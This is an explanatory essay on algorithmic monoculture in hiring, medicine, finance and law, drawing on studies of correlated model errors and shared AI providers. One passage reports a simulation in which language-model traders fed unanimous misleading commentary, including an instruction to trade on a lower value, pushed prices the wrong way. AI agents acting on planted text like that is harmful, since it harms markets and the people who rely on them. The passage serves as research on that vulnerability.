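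When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average value of the first hire rises from 7.14 to 7.39, but that of the second falls from 5.27 to 5.00, so the combined value falls slightly. The second firm has to take the next name on the same list, whereas its own recruiters might have spotted a good candidate whom the first firm had misjudged. The chance that both firms miss the best candidate rises from 11.6% to 12.4%.

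In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival has the algorithm does better with recruiters, so the two firms don't both adopt it. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. At an accuracy of 3, for instance, both firms would average 6.54.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small, such as about 4% in one case with three candidates. Under another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm causes no such loss, and in one simulation with 15 candidates the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. When a loss does occur, firms may not notice it, because each can see that the algorithm outperforms its own recruiters.

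The gap can be much larger with many firms. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) compared a market in which all firms share one estimate of each applicant with a market in which each firm makes its own. In their example of 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 openings, firms with separate estimates hired almost entirely the strongest applicants, while firms sharing one estimate hired some weaker applicants and missed some strong ones. With separate estimates, an applicant needs a high enough score from only one of the 25 firms, and a strong applicant is far more likely to get one than a weak one.

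This result assumes that the firms' errors are independent, that very large errors are rare, and that firms cannot choose their method. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* lets firms choose and found no grave risk from monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan explain that it proved the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what firms get when each chooses for itself. A loss of half would still be serious, but they say that losses are much smaller outside contrived cases. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, add that firms can avoid much of the harm if they allow for competition over the same top-scoring candidates instead of just following the shared scores.

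### Whether the same people fail everywhere

A firm's error rate doesn't show whether other firms make mistakes about the same people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three companies and ten great candidates. If each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, its error rate is 20%. If all three reject the same two, no company accepts those candidates, but if the mistakes fall on different people, at least one company accepts each candidate.

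In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes models more likely to fail the same people. They trained separate models on US census records to predict people's employment, income and health insurance. In one version all the models used the same sample of people, and in the other each had its own sample of the same size. The error rates were almost identical, but with a shared sample more people generally got a wrong prediction from every model. The difference shrank as the samples grew. Failures also overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss the overlap.

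The researchers tested shared underlying models on language and images separately, with mixed results. In the language tests, models that left the shared model unchanged had more failures in common than models that adjusted it, as the researchers had predicted. In the image tests, the models with the most failures in common were those the researchers had trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs, without a shared model. The models built on CLIP may have avoided the quirks of that collection because CLIP had already learned from a much larger one.

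Commercial systems from different companies also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues examined three systems at a time, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on eleven datasets. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. All three failed together on 12.9%, compared with about 2.7% (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472) if their errors had been independent.

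Improving the systems did little to reduce the failures they shared. When one system improved from one year to the next, only about 10% of its improvements were on cases that both other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. In one test, Amazon's system corrected 78 of these shared failures and introduced 78 new ones. Some of the shared failures were on hard cases, since human labellers disagreed more about the facial expressions that every system misread. But every system also misread some expressions that people found clear.

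The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For their 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company trained its models on how each client's current employees played, then used them to decide whether to recommend each applicant. It kept an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications to several employers.

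Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. pymetrics turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so four independent decisions at that rate would reject about 3% of applicants from all four positions (0.418⁴). This comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions, but when the researchers used each position's own rate, they also found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

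The pymetrics data don't prove that sharing a supplier caused the excess, because the researchers couldn't measure how good the applicants were. Some may have been poor candidates for every job they sought. The researchers compared the data with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ much more, so even employers with nothing in common would often reject the same weak applicants.

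The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of pymetrics' models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to jobs like those they had actually sought, they needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### The moral objection

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) ask why such exclusion would be wrong and argue that arbitrariness alone doesn't make it so. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces chooses foolishly, but has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own interests well. Other employers will have different quirks, so an applicant rejected by one will probably have other chances.

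Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when one system replaces thousands of separate decision-makers. Its quirks can then keep the same person out of a large share of the jobs in a field, and harm on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. An algorithm could shut people out this way even if it treated racial groups and both sexes equally by every standard measure, because it might keep misjudging the same individuals. Creel and Hellman extend the objection to different algorithms based on the same data. They would rather make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, than try to remove every quirk from each algorithm.

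Bommasani and colleagues share the concern but accept that some people must be rejected by every employer when there are more candidates than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan base their reply on this point.

### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Even if every firm ranks candidates the same way, someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list. In the example of the ten great candidates, if each of the three companies has only one job, seven candidates will go without one whether or not the companies make the same mistakes.

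In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. They assume that every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, C goes without a job only when it ranks C last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, a chance of one third.

If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Firm 1 hires A under two of its six rankings. Firm 2 then passes over C under the three rankings that place B above C, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. In another six pairs, Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C therefore gets no job in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one third.

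Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing an algorithm could make a whole racial or social group either more or less likely to be shut out, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten of whom belong to one group. With a shared algorithm, all ten will miss out only if it ranks them in the bottom ten. It seems far less likely that 90 separate algorithms would all rank them there. But with separate algorithms, people can miss out without being ranked near the bottom. Someone whom every firm ranks second will have no job if each firm's first choice is a different person.

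Hedden and Raghavan also consider the idea that separate algorithms give more people a chance, because more applications reach a human reader. They compare screening to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start. They think getting past the first screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. The pymetrics evidence is compatible with their argument because it records recommendations, not hires, and a person could fail every pymetrics screen and find work elsewhere.

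A shared algorithm might leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B misses out again. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. To find out, researchers would have to follow applicants for several years, and the pymetrics study did not observe who got jobs.

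The fixed number of jobs is an approximation. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that searches may fail when many firms pursue the same candidates, which could leave some jobs empty.

The claim that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect has better support, because pymetrics' records let researchers check 156 employers at once. US regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined the positions separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed it for Black applicants.

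pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported only combined results and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. A single supplier made the wider check possible, but it took outsiders with access to the data to carry it out, and pymetrics gave that access voluntarily.

### One algorithm made from many

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of accuracy more seriously than the charge of exclusion, but they think a shared algorithm can avoid that loss. Their solution is an ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble made the best hires, followed closely by firms with separate algorithms, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm were somewhat further behind. The ensemble did best because it used every firm's information in each decision, whereas a firm with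 a separate algorithm used only its own information.

Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it explores too little, and an ensemble may also help with this. If a shared algorithm underrates an unfamiliar kind of candidate, firms may never hire anyone of that kind and so never discover the mistake. Separate algorithms make different choices, which produces more information. In simulations of 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate algorithms made better hires than firms that shared an ordinary one. Firms with an ensemble made better hires still, and they learned roughly as much as firms with separate algorithms about which candidates were best.

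Hedden and Raghavan admit that ensembles may be impractical. Someone has to collect the information that each firm would have used, and if it comes from hiring managers' judgement, that means asking all of them. An ensemble also can't correct errors that its component algorithms share.

If a profession relied on one provider's ensemble, an outage or a faulty update could still affect every customer, however many models contributed to the scores. A useful ensemble also requires models that differ from one another, which a market with only one provider might stop producing.

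### Decisions without a quota

Hedden and Raghavan concede that separate algorithms would lead to more hires if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but they object that this amounts to assuming there are more jobs. That objection doesn't apply to diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

Suppose a diagnostic model misses a disease in 10% of the people who have it, and 1,000 people with the disease each seek a second opinion. If the second hospital uses the same model, it will miss the same 100 people. If it uses an equally accurate model with independent errors, the number of people both hospitals miss falls to about 10. But a second, independent model also gives healthy people another chance of a false alarm. If each model wrongly flags 10% of them, 19% will get at least one false alarm, compared with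 10% if the hospitals share a model.

Fraud detection has no quota either. If three banks share a model that wrongly flags 2% of honest customers, 20,000 out of a million can't open an account at any of the three. With independent models, all three banks would reject only about eight (0.02³ × 1,000,000). But separate models also give fraudsters more chances to get through. If each model misses 10% of fraudsters, one who approaches all three banks has a 27% chance of getting past at least one. If the banks share a model, that chance is only 10%, but a fraudster who gets past one bank gets past all three.

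Doctors' errors are not independent of one another, and neither are AI models'. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. The dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did, so a second human opinion was less independent than a patient might assume. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two models and two doctors are too few to establish how the groups compare in general. The study also compared different models, whereas two hospitals using the same model would share all of its errors.

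Competition may also do less to preserve variety in medical diagnosis than in drug development. Hedden and Raghavan expect drug companies that share an algorithm to use its advice in different ways, because only one company can patent a given compound. But a hospital gains nothing by diagnosing a patient differently from another hospital.

Some medical decisions do have a quota. If every transplant centre used the same algorithm to decide who receives a donated kidney, the number of kidneys would limit the number of recipients, much as the number of jobs limits the number of people hired. A bad algorithm could still send kidneys to the wrong patients, but using the same one everywhere would not by itself increase the number of patients who go without.

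## Finance: banks that rely on the same models

One bank's decisions can weaken other banks, whereas a hospital that misreads a scan doesn't make patients at other hospitals sicker. If a bank sells bonds on a model's advice, the price falls for everyone who holds them. If ten banks sell on the same advice, they could push the price down far enough to force further sales, even if selling was sensible for each of them alone. The European Central Bank has published warnings about this for at least two years. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The rise of artificial intelligence* that wide use of AI from a few suppliers could increase operational risk, create suppliers that are too big to fail and encourage investors to herd.

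### How many firms share a provider

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. It found that 69% of those that answered the relevant question used OpenAI's models. Among financial firms alone, the share was 76%, and it was higher for fintechs (newer firms built around technology) than for banks and other traditional institutions.

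| Share using each provider's models | All financial firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% | 48% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% | 12% |
| None | 5% | 2% | 9% | 24% |

Most of these firms did not rely on OpenAI alone, although the report describes its position as single-provider dominance. Based on their answers, financial firms that used any provider used nearly three on average, and OpenAI accounts for less than 30% of all the links between firms and providers. This looks more like the general business market, where many customers pay two companies, than like hospital records. As in that market, the figures don't show whether a firm's second provider could take over the work of its first.

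The survey also gives a small lender the same weight as a global bank, however much each uses a model, and 53% of the financial firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. A few very large banks that all used one model for the same decisions would barely affect these percentages.

Some dependence is indirect, since the survey's totals imply that about 70% of the AI vendors used OpenAI's models too.

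Concentration seems to be rising in Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms to name their main AI suppliers. According to the Financial Stability Board, the top three model providers made up 44% of those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Outside suppliers also provided 33% of British firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier. In the Cambridge data, the top three providers' share is about 60%, but that survey covered only foundation models, the large general-purpose models sold by companies such as OpenAI, while the British one also covered other kinds of AI.

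The effect of a shared fault depends on what firms use the models for. British firms rated only about 16% of their externally supplied AI uses, and 12% of those based on foundation models, as highly material to their business. In the Cambridge survey, the most common uses were internal, such as automating office processes (79% of firms had at least a pilot) and writing software (75%). More sensitive uses were somewhat less common, at 57% for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk. Many of these more sensitive systems probably use older statistical methods and a bank's own data, so they don't necessarily depend on a model that other firms also use.

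Regulators have little information about these dependencies. The Cambridge survey found that only a fraction of regulators collected data on the outside AI suppliers of the firms they supervise, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years. The Financial Stability Board surveyed 28 authorities and found that fewer than half collected AI data every year and none collected it more often. Few had looked closely at whether a firm could replace its AI supplier. The data they collect can also be misleading, because some firms buy a model, modify it and report it as their own.

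### How a shared model could cause a crisis

Suppose one bank's sale lowers a bond's price by 0.5%. If ten banks sell in different months, the price can recover between sales. If all ten sell on the same morning, it falls by about 5%, which may push some of them past their loss limits and make them sell more.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways AI could produce this kind of spiral. The report was written for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Firms that use similar models may take similar positions and react to news in the same way. Automated systems also react quickly, which leaves less time to stop them.

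Rare events are a particular problem because models learn from past data that contain few crises. If every bank's model underestimates the same unlikely loss, they may all take too much of the same risk. When the danger becomes clear, they will all want to exit those positions at the same time.

Trust could make the reversal more abrupt. If a model does well in good times, staff may trust it with decisions it was never tested on. But people tend to abandon an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. If many firms hold positions based on one model, news of a flaw could start a rush to sell before the flaw has caused any losses.

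Cecchetti and colleagues also see a danger in the small number of suppliers. One supplier's failure could affect many institutions, as a cloud outage can, even if the models themselves work well.

These risks predate AI. Risk managers learned from the same textbooks, and four companies already supply more than half the market for financial risk-management systems. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI may make the resulting herding worse, but they don't estimate by how much. They link each feature of AI to the types of systemic risk it could increase, without ranking the links by size. They conclude that existing regulatory tools, such as capital requirements and circuit breakers that pause trading, are broadly adequate if authorities adjust them.

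In November 2026, the ECB extended the argument with *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which considers banks' customers as well as the banks themselves. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the finding that institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, one provider's outage could stop fraud checks at one bank and investment research at another. A bank can also be exposed if AI is changing the business of the companies it lends to.

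Banks may also be financially exposed to the AI providers whose models they use. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes AI financing as opaque because the companies involved own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from one another. If an AI provider failed, a bank that had lent to it and also used its models could lose money and access to the models at the same time.

### Shared behaviour that more models cannot cancel out

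One way to reduce herding is to have more models in the market, so that their mistakes offset one another. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues at MIT and Harvard (2026) tested how far this can work. They divided each AI trader's action into two parts. The first part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, this part is the buying that the $20 gap prompts. The second part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent price trend or to a pessimistic analyst.

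If the second part is independent across traders, one trader's excessive buying tends to offset another's excessive selling. If it is correlated, some of it remains however many traders there are. For *N* traders, the variance of its average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Here *σ*² (sigma squared) is the variance for a single trader and *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between two traders. The first term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. The second doesn't contain *N*, so adding traders cannot reduce the total below it.

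To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. These two figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48, which gives the following results:

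| Models averaged | Variance with the correlation found | Variance if models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Adding a second model achieves half of the possible reduction in variance, and having eight achieves seven-eighths of it. Any further models could add at most the remaining eighth. On these figures, a few different models would be well worth having, but they would leave nearly half of the original variance.

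Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so two models that both reacted sensibly to a trend would also count as correlated. The floor measures how much the models act alike for reasons other than the gap, which can be harmful or harmless depending on whether those reasons are good.

### Whether better models behave more alike

Ross and colleagues then asked which of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models behaved most alike. They compared each pair's correlation with the two models' average capability and with whether the same company had made both. They measured capability by ratings from a public leaderboard and, separately, by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

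Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated on both measures (*p* = 0.001 for the ratings and below 0.001 for the test). Together, capability and shared origin explained 48% of the variation between pairs on the ratings and 58% on the test. Having the same maker had no statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.39 and 0.28, respectively). Ross and colleagues concluded that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

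If this conclusion is right, it weakens the case for making banks use several suppliers. But the evidence about shared providers is limited. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same developer. That is too few to rule out a substantial effect, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer made more similar errors.

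The result for capability is more persuasive because it draws on all 21 pairs, although the pairs are not independent. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of them. The list also includes several small models, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. If a weak model's answers are more erratic, they will correlate less with other models' answers even if it has the same underlying tendencies.

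A higher correlation doesn't necessarily raise the floor. The floor is *ρσ*², and better models might have a smaller *σ*². For example, if *ρ* rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while *σ*² fell from 0.03 to 0.015, the floor would drop from 0.012 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both terms, but they report its effect only on the correlation. Showing that better models are riskier for the system would also require measuring their effect on *σ*².

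In their mathematical model, diversification can help. The model divides the variance into a part that all traders share because they see the same information, a part that only traders using the same family of models share, and a part unique to each trader. Suppose these are 3, 4 and 3. With many traders and one family, the variance can't fall below 3 + 4 = 7. With two equally common families, the minimum is 3 + 4/2 = 5, and with four it is 3 + 4/4 = 4. Adding more families can never bring it below 3, because traders using different models still read the same news.

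### Simulated markets with good and bad information

In Ross and colleagues' market simulations, traders bought and sold a single asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. The AI traders received the price, its recent history, their own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the true value. They traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders bought more than they sold and fell when they sold more.

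The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model, each in a separate market, and measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. For all three models, replacing more noise traders with AI traders reduced the error. When every trader was an AI, the error was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded most cautiously, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly.

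In these runs, sharing a model helped. The traders had a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value, so the more they agreed, the faster the price moved to the right level. This is the experiment's best support for the view that monoculture in finance is often harmless.

The result reversed when the researchers added misleading commentary. In every round, all the AI traders received eight comments claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and that they should use a lower one. Suppose the true value was $120 and the price was $100. A trader that followed the comments and cut the estimate by 25% would value the asset at $90 and sell when it should buy.

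The more AI traders there were, the further the price was from the true value. When they made up the whole market, the tracking error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. With misleading commentary, 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three with neutral commentary. The AI traders also made prices more volatile under both kinds of commentary, though for Haiku and Gemini the increase was larger when the commentary was misleading.

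The experiment shows that a shared false belief can turn helpful agreement into a shared mistake. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen. The comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and included an instruction to trade on the lower value, while real news usually contains some disagreement. Noise traders couldn't be misled because they didn't read anything. Human investors do read the news and sometimes panic together, so a market of people, which Ross and colleagues didn't test, might have done badly as well.

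Each market also contained only one AI model, so the runs can't show whether a mixture of providers would have made the market more stable. If some models had given the comments less weight, their buying might have limited the fall. The experiments were small, with five runs per condition in the first and three in the second. Some of the shared behaviour came from the set-up, because the AI traders started with identical holdings and tended to run out of cash or shares at about the same time.

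Ross and colleagues recognise that a market with one asset and a fixed true value leaves out much of what happens in real markets. Real traders can adapt when they notice everyone else selling, which might dampen a price swing. Real assets are also connected, so losses on one can force sales of another and make the swing worse.

### A simulated run on an investment fund

In May 2026 the ECB published *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different danger. The researchers had AI agents decide whether to keep their shares in an investment fund or redeem them for cash. They varied the market conditions behind the fund, according to Central Banking's *AI architecture ‘a source of financial instability’*.

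If many investors leave a fund, it may have to sell assets cheaply to pay them, and those who stay bear the loss. An investor who thinks the fund is sound may therefore still leave because others might. A shared expectation that others will leave is enough to cause a run, even if the model has made no error.

Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved differently from one another and were harder to predict.

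A simple example suggests why trial and error could produce runs. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while keeping the shares pays 1.2 if most others stay and 0.6 if most leave. After a few bad rounds, an agent's score for staying drops below 1, so it starts to redeem. Once most agents redeem, any agent that tries staying gets 0.6, which keeps its score for staying below 1. Like adopters in Arthur's model, the agents can get stuck, here by redeeming when they would all get more if they all stayed. A language model can consider the fund's condition and what others might do before it has taken any losses.

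The two simulations seem to give conflicting results on whether language models behave alike because they measured different things. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model, which removed much of the variation between answers and left the model's general tendency. An agent in a real market acts on a single answer, so its choices could vary a lot from those of other agents even if their underlying tendencies were similar. Ross's traders also had an estimate of the asset's value to follow, while investors in the fund had to guess what others would do.

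Less frequent runs would be an improvement for regulators, but unpredictable behaviour is harder to stress-test. A stress test estimates what institutions would do in a bad scenario. If the same language model might hold in one trial and redeem in the next, a few calm results are weak evidence that the next episode will also be calm. Anand and colleagues also found that the design of the algorithm mattered even when agents had the same goals and faced the same conditions. Regulators would therefore need to know what kind of AI each firm uses, as well as who supplied it.

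### What has happened in real markets

The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors relied on ChatGPT for its outages to affect trading. It doesn't show that these investors had been trading in the same direction, or that the outages put any institution at risk.

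In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading by similar algorithms helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion from the value of American shares. Those programs were far simpler than language models, and Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. The 2010 crash is good evidence that automated traders can amplify one another's actions, but weaker evidence that this would cause a banking crisis.

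Banks have also lost services together when a shared supplier failed. The AWS outage in October 2025 affected customers of three British banks, but it was a cloud computing failure and didn't involve banks making the same bad decision.

The more serious possibility is that banks using the same language model would misjudge a risk and sell together. So far, this has been observed only in simulations. The lack of a real case is mildly reassuring, especially as firms reported few critical uses of these models in 2025. But it is not strong evidence of safety, because few authorities collect data that would reveal correlated decisions. Prices alone wouldn't show whether a shared model contributed to a sell-off, since banks might all sell for the same good reason.

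The Financial Stability Board suggests studying how markets respond to particular events, such as the introduction of a new trading algorithm. If a provider updated its model on a known date, researchers could similarly check whether banks that used it began to lend or trade differently from banks that didn't. They would need a record of which version each bank used for which decisions, and most regulators don't yet have one.

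## Law: shared research tools and shared models

A court's mistake can outlast the case because courts publish their reasons, and in common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, later courts rely on them. If lawyers and judges use the same few AI models, they could make the same misreading and turn it into law.

### Databases, assistants and models

Two research databases, Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters) and Lexis (owned by LexisNexis), supply lawyers with judgments and statutes. Thomson Reuters now also sells an AI assistant called CoCounsel, and LexisNexis sells one called Lexis+ AI. Specialist firms sell rival assistants for legal research, drafting and document review. The best known are Harvey and Legora. Harvey had more than 3,000 customers in September 2026, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). Legora reported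 more than 2,400 in Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026).

Most of these legal products depend on a few general models. Harvey and Legora both run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Newcomer, *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI*). In August 2026 Thomson Reuters launched a platform built on Anthropic's Claude alongside a model of its own (Blake, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Launches $40M LLM Built on Qwen*). Schoen warns in *AI and the Risks Beneath the Surface* that a change in price or access at one model company could affect dozens of legal products.

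Law firms mostly buy several tools. The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), a membership body that doesn't sell the products, surveyed more than 500 firms in 2026. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, gives the shares that were using or exploring each one:

| Product | All firms | Under 50 lawyers | 700 or more lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 76% | 59% | 88% |
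| CoCounsel | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Claude | 44% | 42% | 64% |
| Harvey | 43% | 22% | 84% |
| Legora | 16% | 6% | 47% |

The shares for the largest firms add up to 326%, so those firms had more than three of the five products on average. The smallest had about 1.7. Many of these tools were still on trial, though. Of the firms with Claude, 68% were only testing it. Harvey seems further along. A year earlier, 71% of the firms with Harvey were only testing it, according to Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*, but such firms were no longer the majority.

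Individual lawyers rely more on one product. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of attorneys used AI, and 63% of those used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users were therefore about 39% of all attorneys surveyed, well short of the whole profession.

Even a firm that pays for Harvey, CoCounsel and Claude could be getting all its answers from Claude.

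The legal databases are probably harder to replace than the AI assistants. The journalist Joanna Goodman reported in June 2026 that the London firm Addleshaw Goddard had built its own AI tool, but that the tool has no access to Lexis or Westlaw content and refers lawyers with legal questions to the firm's research page. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, lets Anthropic's Claude retrieve Westlaw content, and LexisNexis runs Anthropic's legal plugins inside its own platform.

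### How a misreading can become precedent

A higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. Lawyers also cite nonbinding rulings, because a judge may find them persuasive. In *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, Corbo (2026) applies the theory of monoculture to this system and warns that a widely shared algorithm could slowly lower the quality of decisions by creating "dangerous precedents".

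Suppose a state requires landlords to give "reasonable notice" before entering a tenant's home, and its courts have always judged what is reasonable by the circumstances. A few hours might be enough for a leaking pipe, while a tenant who has to move a sick relative might need a week before building work. California's law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable. When lawyers in the first state ask a model trained on far more text from California than from their own state what reasonable notice means, the answer they get is 24 hours.

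Suppose a landlord's lawyer asks an AI research tool how much notice is reasonable and writes its answer, 24 hours, in a brief. The tenant's lawyer uses a different product built on the same model and gets the same answer, so she argues only that the notice came two hours late. The judge finds that it came on time and writes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable.

The databases then add the judgment. It may not bind any other court, but research tools can retrieve it for every lawyer who asks about notice. If an appeal court repeats the 24-hour rule, the state's trial courts have to follow it. When a company next trains a model on judgments, the training data will include the rule as that state's law.

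Checking citations is the usual protection against AI errors, and it would have caught the error in the first brief, because no case in that state supported the model's reading of the law. After the judgment, a lawyer who checks will find a real case that supports that reading. After the appeal, the reading is arguably no longer an error, since the appeal court has the authority to settle the point. But tenants will have lost a protection without any court weighing the reasons for removing it.

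The full loop is hypothetical, but parts of it exist. Goodman reports that by 9 June 2026 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court cases with AI hallucinations, mostly invented case law. Some judges have made the same mistake in their own decisions, according to Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*. Invented cases are easier to catch than real cases that the model describes incorrectly, because a search for an invented case turns up nothing.

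Thomson Reuters trained its own model on content from its legal database Westlaw and other products, starting from Alibaba's open model Qwen (Constantin, 2026, *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen*). By August, the company had used less than 10% of its content. Rivals can obtain many judgments elsewhere, but they can't freely copy the commentary that Thomson Reuters' editors add, so training on that commentary could also strengthen the company's position.

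A reader of the Slaw column suggested detecting convergence by counting how many different authorities judges cite and measuring how similar their judgments are in comparable cases. Comparing the results with those from before AI would show whether judgments have become more alike, although a change in the law could also make them so.

### What 26 models call reasonable

The 24-hour answer comes from an experiment in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies about 25 quantities that the law might judge by what is reasonable, such as the length of a traffic stop. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question, giving a number without any reasoning.

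The researchers concluded that the models generally tracked human judgments. Some of the median answers were still far apart:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

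On these questions, the models favoured governments and companies more than people did. Patel and colleagues call this finding preliminary, because they hadn't designed the questions to test for it. The models' answers also resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates slightly more than those of other groups.

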